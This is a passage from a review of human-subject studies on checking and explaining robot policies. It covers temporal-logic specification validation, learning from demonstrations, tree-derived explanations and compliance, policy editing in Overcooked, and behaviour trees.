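The instructions may have contributed to this. Three winning paths were enough to unlock the answer "valid", which people could easily take to mean that three were enough evidence. A confirmed losing path, by contrast, proves that a specification is invalid. If the software enforced both requirements strictly, every wrong answer in the feedback group must have been an approval of an invalid specification, except for a few where people gave up on a question. The paper doesn't break down each group's errors this way.

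Across all the groups, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the follow-up did not clearly replicate the first study's bias towards approval. The follow-up had less than a third as many responses, so it could have missed the effect. Reducing the answer options from three to two could also have removed part of the effect, because people no longer had to identify the right kind of invalidity. Approval bias in checking robot rules is plausible and worrying, but the evidence for it is weaker than the first study's large effects suggest.

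The evidence for overconfidence was stronger. People's confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups. People with more science and engineering experience were more confident, and this correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.530) than for right ones (0.320).

Feedback seemed to make the task less unpleasant. Of the fourteen people who described being confused or frustrated, eight were in the group that drew paths without feedback and one was in the feedback group. This could matter for people who have to check specifications regularly, even if their accuracy stays the same.

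### Learning a policy from demonstrations

Siu and colleagues also proposed showing a specification together with examples of the behaviour it produces. A separate line of research teaches people robot policies through examples alone. Its results look much better, although the tests are easier.

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, taught 24 people the policies of three simulated robots. One did rescue work, another navigated a room and the third sorted recycling. For each robot, people saw 25 examples, each pairing a state with the robot's action in it. Depending on the condition, software chose the examples, people chose them by setting up situations and asking what the robot would do, or people could mix the two methods.

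In the mixed condition, the software chose examples by modelling what a learner might believe. It starts with a few dozen hypotheses about the robot, such as "it does the nearest task first", and gives each one a probability b(e). After an example I, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

b′(e) ∝ Pr(I | e) · b(e)

If hypothesis e predicts a different action from the one in the example, Pr(I | e) is low and e becomes less probable. The software then plans a series of examples that should leave the learner with beliefs that predict the robot's actions well.

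People correctly predicted the robot's action in 75% of the test questions on average. How the examples were chosen had no significant effect on their understanding of the policy (p = 0.17). Qian and Unhelkar emphasize the recycling robot, for which people averaged 90% when they chose some of the examples themselves and 68% when the software chose them all. But only eight people used each method with each robot, and the software-only method used an older algorithm, so the difference may not come from letting people choose.

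Many people found the navigation robot the hardest, although it had only 400 states and the recycling robot had about 80,000. It sometimes drove backwards and used only odd-numbered doors, which people didn't expect. Examples work well when the policy resembles what people would have guessed, but a safety check is mainly about the cases where it doesn't.

### Unexpected objects and wrong examples

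A later experiment, reported in *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2024), included such cases. It used a real robot that sorted blocks, preferring tall ones to small ones and, among blocks of the same height, red to green. Twenty-four people learned its policy, some from a simulation alone and others from the simulation and the physical robot. People in both groups each saw around 50 simulated examples.

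In ordinary scenes, people who had only the simulation answered 97% of questions correctly, and people who also had the physical robot answered 100% correctly. In scenes that the robot's designers had not planned for, such as two objects in one place or a change in the lighting, the figures were 75% and 81%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may simply have guessed, correctly, that the robot would ignore unfamiliar objects.

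For five of the questions about ordinary scenes, people had to design a scene in which the robot would take a particular action, such as picking up a tall red block from a given place when at least four objects were on the table. This is close to validation, because a checker has to do the same kind of search to find a losing plan. People were almost perfect at it, but they were told which outcome to aim for, while a safety checker has to think of the bad outcome as well as the scene that leads to it. The policy was also simple enough to reduce to a short list of preferences.

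The physical robot let people test things that no written policy would mention. One participant offered the robot a green pack of gum to see whether it would treat the gum as a green block, and another put a shoe on the table. The robot's state had no value for shoes, so someone reading the policy couldn't have traced what would happen. Examples like these show how the cameras and the policy behave together, which even a perfect reader couldn't learn from the rules alone.

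Demonstrations usually show the robot doing the right thing. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried showing people wrong behaviour too, since this helps students in mathematics lessons. The study taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots, one that delivered packages by taxi and one that could ride a skateboard. All of them saw the same correct demonstrations, and the groups differed only in the exercises that followed:

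1. The control group predicted the robot's path in a new scene.
2. The self-explanation group did the same and explained their reasoning.
3. The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path based on a common misunderstanding, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave the right path with their reasoning.

Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 people came back for another one a day or so later. The type of exercise had no significant effect on the number of correct paths in either test (p = 0.528 and p = 0.873), and the results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Narayan nevertheless claims better retention in the thesis's abstract, because the two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got slightly worse. Those differences were not significant either (p = 0.590 for correct paths). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation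 group didn't return, compared with two in each of the other groups, so the people who came back may not have been typical.

The written explanations are more informative than the test scores. Fifteen of the 25 people who gave explanations reasoned mostly about costs and benefits, such as whether a detour to a recharging station was worth the extra steps. They generally did better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or just restated the goal. Good learners may reason this way anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that teaching it would help. But it suggests that people who learn well from examples do so by working out the rule behind them, which raises the question of whether they would have learned faster if they had been told the rule.

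### Rules with examples beside them

None of these three studies answers that question, because none had a group that received written rules. Their high scores also can't be compared with the 45% from capture the flag, since predicting one action is much easier than judging every plan a specification allows. The follow-up by Hurley and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because everyone had the written rule and some also worked with examples. But they had to produce the examples themselves and often got them wrong. Nobody in these studies received a written rule together with correct, well-chosen examples of what it permits.

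Software can already generate such examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes *STL Debugger*, a tool that lets a person write a formula, see example behaviour that fits it, and revise the formula if the behaviour isn't what they meant. Its developers say they found it useful in their own work on dangerous traffic situations, even with their backgrounds in logic. They don't report a test with other users.

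Much would depend on which examples the software shows. Random ones might all be winning plans, which would encourage people to approve. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing behaviour that only just satisfies the rule. Signal temporal logic allows this because a formula can have a score as well as a true-or-false value. For "always keep more than one square from red", the score is the smallest value of (distance − 1) over the whole plan, so a score just above zero means the robot nearly broke the rule.

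This would reveal some faults, such as a safe distance that is too short, but it could miss others. In the invented game, the robot that stops at the flag doesn't come close to breaking the first version of the rule. If the winning robot goes home by the same route it took to the flag, the two plans have the same score. The losing plan is a problem because it goes against what the engineer wanted, and the formula contains no information about that.

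If the engineer can state exactly what counts as a loss, software can search for a losing plan, as the theorem-proving program did with the Pong tree. A person is most useful when nobody has fully written down the goal, which is often the case for real robots, with requirements such as watching out for nearby cyclists. The experiments used games with clear winners because the researchers needed to know the right answers, so they tested people on a task that software could have done.

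Siu and colleagues also propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. This would stop people from approving whatever is in front of them, but they would also know that one of the options is safe, whereas a real robot's rules may not be.

Teaching people to look for failures seems more promising but is equally untested. One participant in the follow-up imagined that the robot was trying to get tagged, then checked whether the rules would allow that and whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time. Anyone who did this with the invented rule would have a good chance of finding the fault, because the rule lets the robot lose by walking to the flag and stopping there. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to find such cases, and testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants are already better at it than experts in formal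 methods.

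## Deciding whether to follow a robot's advice

Once a robot is running, its supervisor often only has to accept or reject individual recommendations, such as entering a room without protective equipment, rather than approve all the robot's rules. The supervisor usually can't check a recommendation directly because the robot has sensors that the person lacks. An explanation could show when the advice is likely to be wrong, but it could also just make the advice more convincing.

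### Compliance and correct decisions

Compliance is how often a person follows the advice. A decision is correct if the person follows good advice or rejects bad advice. Researchers sometimes treat compliance as a sign of trust, as Wang, Pynadath and Hill did in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. That is reasonable, but more compliance improves decisions only if the extra advice people follow is good.

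Suppose a robot inspects 20 rooms and recommends whether to wear a mask in each. Its recommendation is right for 14 of them.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations followed | 12 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Bad recommendations followed | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Compliance | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The explanation raises compliance from 70% to 95%, but people make three more mistakes. When there are only two options, the two measures are linked:

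correct decisions = recommendations followed + bad recommendations − 2 × bad recommendations followed

With the explanation, the total is 19 + 6 − 12 = 13. An experimenter who reports only compliance omits the last term, the one that matters for safety.

### A robot that reports what it has learned

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) tested explanations that a robot generated from a decision tree. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes the experiment and reanalyzes its data. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk searched 45 simulated locations with a robot. The robot entered each location first, checked it with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and then advised them whether to put on protective gear.

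The gear always neutralized a threat but took a little time to put on. Entering a dangerous location without it meant a simulated death and a large time penalty. The researchers scripted the sensor readings, so everyone got the same recommendations in the same order, and only the messages differed:

- With no explanation, the robot gave only its assessment of the location.
- With an explanation of the decision, it added the reason, such as a chemical reading.
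- With an explanation of the decision and the learning, it also reported how the outcome had changed its policy.

The robot learned by trial and error and represented its current policy as a decision tree. It explained a decision by turning the path through the tree into a sentence, and explained its learning by describing what had changed in the tree since the last update. Participants read the sentences but never saw the tree.

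The team's earlier robots planned with an explicit model of the probabilities in their world. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, filled sentence templates from that model, so a robot could state that it was 67% confident. The tree let the team explain a policy learned without such a model and report changes in that policy. However, the sample sentences from the tree give no level of confidence, which could have helped a supervisor decide when to be careful.

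People who got both explanations followed the robot's advice significantly more often than either of the other groups and made significantly more correct decisions. Gurney and colleagues report no such advantage for people who got only the explanation of the decision, a sentence taken from the path through the tree. The gain apparently came only when the message about learning was added.

The type of explanation seems to have had a small effect on compliance. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), which covers the 148 participants with complete data, it accounts for 4% of the variation in compliance after the first location. The p-value is about 0.052 (F(2,145) = 3.011), just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Neither reanalysis gives the average for each group. If the three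 groups were equal in size and two of them complied equally often, 4% would mean that the third differed from them by about 8 percentage points, or three to four locations.

### Whether people caught more errors

The robot was wrong about five of the 45 locations, so someone who always followed its advice would have made 40 correct decisions. The 159 people in Gurney and colleagues' analysis averaged only 29.4.

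This makes it hard to interpret the increase in correct decisions. The average person made 15.6 wrong decisions. At most five of these can have come from following bad advice, so at least 10.6, or about two-thirds, came from rejecting good advice. Anything that made people more willing to follow advice would therefore tend to improve their scores. If a person followed nine more recommendations at random, about eight would be good and one bad, so the person would make about seven more correct decisions without getting any better at spotting errors.

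The published averages can't show how many errors people caught. An average of 29.4 could come from a group that rejected all five bad recommendations and followed 24.4 good ones, or from a group that followed all five bad recommendations and 29.4 good ones. Counting the bad recommendations each group rejected would measure this directly.

The extra compliance came mainly from people following advice not to wear the gear. This advice is riskier to follow, since wearing the gear unnecessarily wastes only a little time. Two of the robot's five mistakes were deadly, meaning it called a dangerous place safe, and the other three were harmless. Counting correct decisions gives a short delay the same weight as a simulated death, so some people with low scores may just have been cautious.

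The message about learning could still have helped people catch errors. In one example, the robot says that it was wrong about an unemployment office and has updated its model, but that it will make the same recommendation if it gets the same readings again. A careful reader would take this as a warning to reject the advice next time, but someone reading quickly might notice only that the robot admitted its mistake and is learning, and trust it more. Either reaction could lead to more correct decisions.

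The experiment also can't separate the effect of the message's content from the effect of admitting an error. The team had tested acknowledging mistakes separately from explaining recommendations in an earlier experiment with 53 West Point cadets. Including a group that got an apology after each mistake but no information about the tree would have allowed the same comparison here.

### Habits, outcomes and ratings

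People's habits predicted their compliance better than the type of explanation did. Participants who followed the robot's first recommendation later complied about 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The robot made its first mistake at the sixth location, and people who followed its advice at the seventh complied about 19 points more often from then on. Adding that decision to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 4% to 22%.

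A questionnaire about how much people generally trust others was less useful. Each extra point on its scale was associated with about 5 percentage points less compliance, the opposite of what its designers would expect, and scores didn't predict whether people followed the first recommendation. A team that wants to know which supervisors accept advice too readily would probably learn more by watching them make a few decisions, especially after a mistake.

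Gurney and colleagues found that people who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, even after controlling for how often they followed its advice and which explanation they got. Each extra correct decision went with a rating about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale. The researchers interpret this as a bias, because the robot had given everyone identical advice.

The regression suggests something more specific. Following a bad recommendation adds one to a person's compliance and takes one away from their correct decisions, while following a good one adds one to both. The coefficients are 4.522 for the share of correct decisions and −5.211 for the share of advice followed. Combining them gives:

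- one more good recommendation followed: (4.522 − 5.211) / 45 = −0.015 points
- one more bad recommendation followed: (−4.522 − 5.211) / 45 = −0.216 points

So people seem to have rated the robot lower for the bad advice they acted on, and given it almost no credit for the good advice. A supervisor who rejected the bad advice by luck would therefore rate the robot too highly. Ratings can mislead in this way even when the explanation has no effect on them. The Minecraft experiment showed a separate problem, in which a visible tree produced more flattering ratings.

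### Eight ways to support a suggestion

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared a tree with other kinds of explanation in a task where blind agreement hurt performance more. Their 286 participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as which season would suit a hiker who likes cool weather and is allergic to flowers. A virtual agent, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer to each question. Five of the suggestions were wrong, so someone who always agreed would have got nine right.

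Each participant saw one kind of explanation, or none. The decision tree was a flow chart with three true-or-false checks. Other kinds included a counterfactual explanation, which described how the situation would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right, and a case-based explanation, which showed three similar situations with their answers. After the questions, participants rated how explainable the suggestions were on 30 items, with a maximum total of 210 points, and filled in a standard trust questionnaire.

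| Explanation | Explainability (standard deviation) | Trust (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 (24.2) | 64.7 (10.5) |
| Similar cases | 172 (18.3) | 66.2 (7.5) |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 (18.3) | 63.5 (9.0) |
| Relevance score for each feature | 167 (30.3) | 61.8 (11.1) |
| Share of experts choosing the answer | 166 (25.4) | 60.5 (11.8) |
| Decision tree | 164 (34.7) | 61.0 (10.4) |
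| None | 158 (35.3) | 63.1 (12.1) |
| Probability of each answer | 145 (42.3) | 61.3 (7.9) |

The tree ranked sixth of eight for explainability and was significantly better than only the probabilities (p = 0.039). Its scores varied almost twice as much as those for the single sentence, so some people may have found the flow chart clear and others confusing. Trust did not differ significantly between any of the explanations.

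The type of explanation had no significant effect on the number of correct answers, the time people took, or how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions. But with about 36 people per group, the true difference between two groups would have to be about 0.66 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Given these results, a large effect of trees is unlikely, but a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

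Silva and colleagues also conclude that explainability improves performance, because people who gave higher explainability ratings got slightly more answers right (ρ = 0.15). This correlation accounts for about 2% of the variation in rankings. But participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, and gave the ratings at the end. Those who had done well may have given higher ratings for that reason, much like the people who rated the reconnaissance robot.

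One result in the appendix suggests that trees can make wrong advice more persuasive. Participants rated how much they agreed with each suggestion. For wrong suggestions, average agreement was 10.8 with the tree, −13.7 with the relevance scores and −13.5 with the single sentence, and the tree differed significantly from both (p = 0.018 and p = 0.020). These p-values are probably too low, because the analysis treats about 1,400 ratings as independent although each person gave up to five of them. Despite the difference in stated agreement, the answers participants chose did not differ significantly.

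The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and each wrong suggestion came with an explanation that supported it. They also presented the agent as a different robot for every question, so participants couldn't learn where a particular robot tended to go wrong. A supervisor who works with one robot for months can learn this, and a tree would probably help most by making it easier to learn.

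The two experiments give no good evidence that tree-derived explanations help people catch errors. The evidence that these explanations make people agree with the robot is somewhat better but still weak. In the reconnaissance task, more agreement was mostly good because the robot was usually right. With a less reliable robot, more agreement could do harm, as could people's tendency to approve faulty rules after finding one plan that works.

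### What a sentence leaves out

Neither experiment showed people the whole policy. The reconnaissance robot's sentences described one path or a recent change, and the flow charts in the question-answering study each supported a single answer. An invented policy for the reconnaissance robot shows what a path can hide:

```
Has the chemical sensor detected anything?
  yes:  DANGEROUS
  no:   Does the camera show a gunman?
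          yes:  DANGEROUS
          no:   SAFE
```

For an apparently safe building, the robot could truthfully report that its sensor had found no chemicals and its camera had shown no gunmen. A person reading that report couldn't tell that the policy ignores the microphone, so the robot would call the building safe even if the microphone had picked up people planning an ambush. Anyone who reads the whole tree can see that it contains no test for sound, but someone who reads only the reports has to notice, over many buildings, that the robot never mentions sound.

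The sentence covers only one path through the tree, so it leaves out more of the policy as the policy grows. But it is quicker to read, which matters when a person has to decide within seconds. A supervisor might do best to study the tree beforehand and use the sentence during the job.

Newer methods add steps between the policy and the explanation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils a policy into a decision tree, extracts the path for the current state, and has a language model put that path into words. The wording can be more natural than a template, but the tree only approximates the policy, and the language model could add a plausible reason that isn't in the path. Software can at least check whether the tree's action matches the one the robot has chosen. If they differ, the supervisor should get a warning instead of the explanation, because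 the path explains a decision the robot didn't make.

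## Correcting a robot by editing its policy

A supervisor who can change the robot's policy doesn't have to catch the same bad recommendation every time. But editing a policy demands more than reading it, because the supervisor has to find the branch that produced the unwanted action, choose a change that fixes it, and foresee what that change will do in the other states that reach the same branch.

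A decision tree is easier to correct than a neural network because each edit affects a limited set of states. Changing the action at a leaf affects only the states that end there. Moving a threshold affects only the states that reach that test and whose tested value lies between the old and new thresholds. In a neural network, changing a single weight can alter the robot's choices in almost any state.

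### An edit that spoils another situation

A worker wants to fix the fetching robot's standstill, in which the bench is empty and she and the robot wait for each other at the shelf. She finds the branch easily, since only two tests lead to WAIT. Replacing WAIT with DELIVER would remove the safety rule altogether, so she adds a test that limits the change to the situation she was in:

```
Is the robot carrying a part?
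  yes:  Is a person within 1 metre of the shelf?
          yes:  Is the bench empty?
                  yes:  DELIVER
                  no:   WAIT
          no:   DELIVER
  no:   Are fewer than 3 parts left on the bench?
          yes:  FETCH
          no:   PARK
```

The robot now delivers to the waiting worker. A week later, the bench is empty because the shift has ended, and a cleaner is wiping the shelf. The robot is still carrying a part, so it follows the new branch and puts the part down on the cleaner's hand.

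The worker read the tree correctly and kept her edit narrow, but she wrongly assumed that every state with an empty bench and a person nearby would look like the one she had seen. Rearranging the tests would not have solved the problem, because no value in the state distinguishes a waiting worker from a cleaner with a hand on the shelf. The robot needs another sensor reading, or a new action such as stopping short of the shelf and holding the part out.

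An editor also has to check that the error comes from the tree, because a wrong input, such as ConceptTree's value for the bread in the microwave, can make a correct tree take the wrong branch.

### Editing a teammate between games

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja and colleagues let people edit their partner's policy in Overcooked. They first showed why someone might want to. In one kitchen, a player put ingredients on the central counter for a publicly available trained agent to pick up, which saves both cooks a lot of walking. The agent hadn't learned this strategy and stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored 0. The team scored 40 when the player, who had to do all the adapting, stopped handing things over and worked separately.

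Fifty people aged 18 to 32, most with an engineering background, took part in the main experiment. They played four games in each of two kitchens, and the researchers told them to aim for the highest score in the fourth game. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass items across it. In the Optional Collaboration kitchen, each cook can work alone, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more points, and the cooks can make these by sharing ingredients.

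There were ten people in each of five groups:

| Group | What people saw between games | How the teammate changed |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | The tree, in an editor | The person edited it |
| Retraining | The updated tree | Software retrained it for five minutes |
| Visible fixed tree | The tree | It didn't |
| Hidden fixed tree | Nothing | It didn't |
| Neural network | Nothing | It didn't |

The first four groups started with the same tree in each kitchen. For the retraining group, the software built a model of how the person played, trained the tree to work with that model, and kept the old tree if the new one did worse in simulation. The neural network had trained with partners of widely varying skill.

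People in the editing group could add or remove tests, choose which value a test used, and change the actions at the leaves. They could build a tree up to four tests deep and had no time limit. The state consisted of 13 yes-or-no values, such as what each cook was holding, and the actions were whole errands, such as getting an onion. Each leaf could assign probabilities to several actions, and the teammate chose among them at random. This randomness makes faults harder to trace, because a strange move may come from chance rather than a wrong test.

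Participants started from trees with only two leaves in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration. Paleja and colleagues had trained trees with 256 leaves, because small ones were difficult to train, and then removed every branch that no state could reach. For example, if one test establishes that the cook is holding an onion, a second test for the onion further down can have only one answer, so no state reaches the other branch. Because participants started with only one or two tests, they were closer to writing a policy than to correcting one.

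### Whether editing improved the team

The paper plots the scores game by game without listing the averages. The significance tests for the change over four games, and for the fourth game itself, give this picture:

| | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement from first to fourth game | No group | Editing and retraining (both p < 0.01) |
| Groups that the network beat in the fourth game | Editing, visible tree, hidden tree (all p < 0.01) | Retraining, visible tree, hidden tree (all p < 0.01) |
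| Groups that editing beat in the fourth game | None | Visible tree |

So editable trees beat a fixed, visible tree in one of the two kitchens, but they didn't beat the opaque network in either. In Optional Collaboration, the improvement over four games was consistent across editors. With ten people, a p-value below 0.01 on the test used means that at most two editors can have done worse in the fourth game than in the first. But Paleja and colleagues don't report testing whether editors improved more than the groups whose teammate stayed the same, so practice may account for some of the gain.

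The network also played much better than the tree before any editing. With the simulated partners from training, the network averaged 295 points in Optional Collaboration and the tree averaged 171. In Forced Coordination, the averages were 403 and 315. In the fourth game of Optional Collaboration, the editors' scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played with the network, which suggests that editing reduced the gap. This is weak evidence that the two groups performed equally well, because a study with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. A fairer comparison would start with a tree that plays as well as the network.

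Learned teammates of both kinds fell well short of what simple rules can achieve. In Optional Collaboration, two hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408, and two that worked separately scored 306. No group of people came near 408, although programs that play each other have the advantage of no misunderstandings.

Seeing the tree without being able to change it had no measurable benefit over having the same tree hidden. Similarly, players in the Minecraft study built no faster with the full tree on the screen than with no explanation. The lack of benefit is even less surprising here, because a person can work out most of a two-leaf tree by playing one game with it.

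In Forced Coordination, the editors' results seem to have varied widely. In the third and fourth games, several editors outscored everyone who played with the network. Yet when Paleja and colleagues compared each person's best score over the four games, the lead of those who played with the network was most significant over the editors (p < 0.001) and least significant over people with the hidden tree (p < 0.05). The groups were the same size, so this ordering suggests that the editors ranked lowest overall. The editors' scores fell after the first game and recovered in the last.

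Paleja and colleagues connect this dip to a theory of human teams, in which new members go through conflict before they settle into a way of working. A simpler explanation is that people broke a policy that worked and then repaired it. They had good reason to experiment, since they knew only the fourth game mattered. Someone who edits a real robot's policy during a shift can't treat the first three attempts as practice.

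### Who benefited, and how they felt about it

In Optional Collaboration, people who were more familiar with decision trees improved more over the four games (F = 7.448, p < 0.01) and scored higher in the last game. Experience with video games made no significant difference. Paleja and colleagues take this as a sign that people with an engineering background gain more from interpretable models.

That may be true, but the analysis seems to cover all five groups, two of which never saw a tree. People who are familiar with trees might also be better at planning, which would help them at Overcooked in any group. Showing that familiarity helps people edit would require a stronger link in the editing group than in the others.

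Ratings did not differ between groups in Forced Coordination. In Optional Collaboration, editors found the teamwork more fluent than people with the retrained or hidden tree did (both p < 0.01), and they also viewed the teammate more positively. The editors' ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who played with the network. Paleja and colleagues credit these benefits to interaction with the tree, but they report no significant difference between editing a tree and only seeing one, which is the comparison that isolates interaction. People generally gave better ratings to teammates that scored more, so the editors may have been rating the results.

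The editor's usability scores varied widely, with an average of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Some scores were above 75, which the researchers count as good, and others were below 35, which they count as poor.

Based on these results, they recommend learning methods that produce better trees, training that rewards cooperation over working side by side, editors that suit people of different abilities, and studies with many more games. They also suggest that software could check an edit for logical inconsistencies or simulate the new policy before the next game. This last suggestion is probably the most useful for safety. In the fetching robot's case, the software could list every kind of state in which the edited tree chooses a different action, starting with "person within 1 metre, robot delivers".

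### Repair by experts

Engineers with the right tools can repair decision trees far too large for anyone to read. In *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) trained a network to steer a wheeled robot around obstacles and pedestrians, then distilled it into a tree with a version of VIPER. They wrote software to find and change the leaves responsible for three faults. The state had 213 values, 210 of which recorded where obstacles were around the robot at the current moment and the two before it.

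The first fault was freezing, in which the robot stops for an obstacle that is never going to move. The software corrects it as follows:

1. Go through all the leaves and select those with the action "stop".
2. Keep the ones in which the obstacles can be stationary for all three moments.
3. Replace "stop" with a turn away from the side that has more obstacles.

The edit changed 30 of the tree's 311 leaves and reduced freezing from 28% of runs to none. However, a leaf can cover both states with stationary obstacles and states with moving ones, and the software treats such a leaf as stationary. The robot may therefore turn in some situations where it used to stop for a pedestrian. Roth and colleagues report how often the edited tree froze but not how often it crashed, so it's unclear whether this caused any harm.

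The second fault was oscillation, in which the robot keeps swerving towards an obstacle and away again. The software ran a different tree in 20 simulations, noted which leaves were active when the robot oscillated, and gave 11 of them a slower version of the same movement. Roth and colleagues then tested the policy on an arrangement of obstacles not used in training.

| Policy | Runs with a crash | Runs with oscillation | Average reward per step |
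|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0% | 100% | 0.226 |
| Extracted tree | 67% | 95% | −0.276 |
| Tree after the edit | 4% | 6% | 0.241 |

The edit was meant to make the robot's path smoother, but it also cut crashes from 67% of runs to 4%, probably because a slower robot has more time to turn. This side effect would have been hard to predict from the tree. Roth and colleagues describe the crashing as resolved, which slightly overstates the result, since the original network didn't crash at all in this test.

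The third repair had less welcome side effects. In a simulated warehouse, a robot that was supposed to follow a person sometimes got in their way. The software changed 381 leaves, nearly half of those in the tree, and the blocking stopped, but the robot's average path grew from 9.45 to 17.3 metres. Roth and colleagues consider the longer path acceptable if the robot doesn't obstruct people, and in a warehouse they may well be right. But they learned of the increase by running the edited policy, since the length of a path depends on hundreds of successive decisions and isn't written at any leaf.

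These repairs show that a tree's structure is useful to experts and their software, but not that a supervisor could make the same repairs. Roth and colleagues knew what kind of leaf to look for, could write a program to find it, and had a simulator to measure the result. A warehouse worker who sees the robot freeze has none of these things, and would be looking for 30 leaves in a tree of 621 nodes. The work included no tests with users. Because the experts didn't need to read the whole tree, the repairs are better evidence of how easily software can search a tree than of how well people understand one.

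### Behaviour trees

Engineers who want to edit a robot's policy by hand often use behaviour trees. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour trees and state machines as the two most widely adopted ways to coordinate a robot's skills. A state machine is a set of modes, such as "fetching" and "waiting", with arrows for the events that switch the robot from one mode to another.

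The leaves of a behaviour tree are conditions, which check something, and actions, which do something. A signal called a tick starts at the top many times a second and travels down through the branches. Each node that receives it reports success, failure or "running" to the node above. Control nodes at the branching points use these reports to decide what to run next:

- A sequence runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds if they all succeed.
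- A fallback, also called a selector, tries its children from left to right until one succeeds or is still running. It fails only if they all fail.
- A decorator changes how a single child runs, for example by retrying it up to three times.
- A parallel node runs several children in the same tick and applies a rule about how many have to succeed.

Here is the fetching robot's original policy as a behaviour tree, with the left-to-right order running down the page:

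```
Fallback
  Sequence
    Carrying a part?
    Fallback
      Sequence
        Person within 1 metre of the shelf?
        WAIT
      DELIVER
  Sequence
    Fewer than 3 parts left?
    FETCH
  PARK
```

Suppose the robot is carrying a part and a person is 0.8 metres from the shelf. Both conditions succeed, WAIT starts, and its "running" status passes to the top of the tree, so the tick skips everything further down the page. The next tick starts from the top. Once the person has left, the distance condition fails and the inner fallback moves on to DELIVER.

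This behaviour tree resembles the decision tree, but the two differ when an action fails. If the shelf is full, DELIVER can't succeed. The robot with the decision tree will keep trying to deliver, because its state hasn't changed. In the behaviour tree, the failure passes up to the top fallback, which tries the next branch. If fewer than three parts are left, the robot then goes to fetch another part while still holding one in its gripper.

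A person therefore has to know what each action reports, as well as the values in the state, to predict what a robot will do from its behaviour tree. The effects of an edit are also harder to contain, because changing when DELIVER reports failure can start FETCH in a branch that the editor hasn't touched. Ghzouli and colleagues note that the software libraries don't all define the control nodes in the same way, so experience with one tool may not carry over to another.

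### What practitioners report

Ghzouli and colleagues studied how people who build robots experience behaviour trees. Their paper is a preprint under review, so the results may change. In the first of the study's two parts, one of the researchers visited a team at a Swedish carmaker once a week for three months and helped them use a behaviour tree for a robot arm that picks and places parts. A safety expert and an industrial researcher took part throughout, and a robotics expert only at the beginning. None of them had worked with behaviour trees before.

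The second part was an online survey, which the researchers advertised on LinkedIn and a robotics forum. They analyzed answers from 34 people who had used behaviour trees, 23 of whom worked in industry and 10 in academia.

Most respondents thought that behaviour trees helped, with 79% agreeing that the trees make decision-making more readable and 3% disagreeing. Asked how the trees had affected people's understanding of what the robot was doing, 72% reported an improvement, 17% no clear effect and 10% a negative effect. For communication within the project, 57% had noticed an improvement and the other 43% had noticed no difference.

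The safety expert's experience is the most relevant to supervision. She had struggled to follow the decisions of the team's previous system, which made risk assessments difficult. She said that with the behaviour tree, the team could add the requirements of operators and safety experts early.

These results are all perceptions, since nobody in the study had to predict a robot's action or find an unsafe branch. Siu and colleagues' experiment showed that people's confidence can be a poor guide to whether they are right. The survey also excluded people who had never used behaviour trees, and it would tend to miss those who tried them, found them confusing and stopped using them. The respondents were mostly experienced engineers, so their answers may not apply to operators. One respondent said that behaviour trees helped with other developers but made no difference with less technical colleagues,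 while another said that less technical people appreciated the picture.

The most common difficulty, reported by about 84% of respondents, was deciding how much detail to put into the tree. An engineer can represent a movement as a single leaf, "move to shelf", or as separate leaves for looking up the location, planning a route and driving there. The finer version exposes more of the robot's reasoning but makes the tree bigger. Respondents had no majority preference for high, moderate or low detail. One wrote that "visualizing large trees can sometimes be intimidating", especially if the trees are too granular, and that it takes a while to "rewire your brain" to read them. They still thought the benefits of modular behaviour outweighed this.

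Respondents split evenly on whether too much detail makes a tree harder to maintain, with 43% on each side. The industrial researcher at the carmaker found that even a short task with a few possible detours produced a huge number of branches. Those detours include the robot's responses when something goes wrong, so a team that simplifies the tree by moving them into ordinary code may hide what a safety checker most needs to see.

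### Building a tree with an assistant

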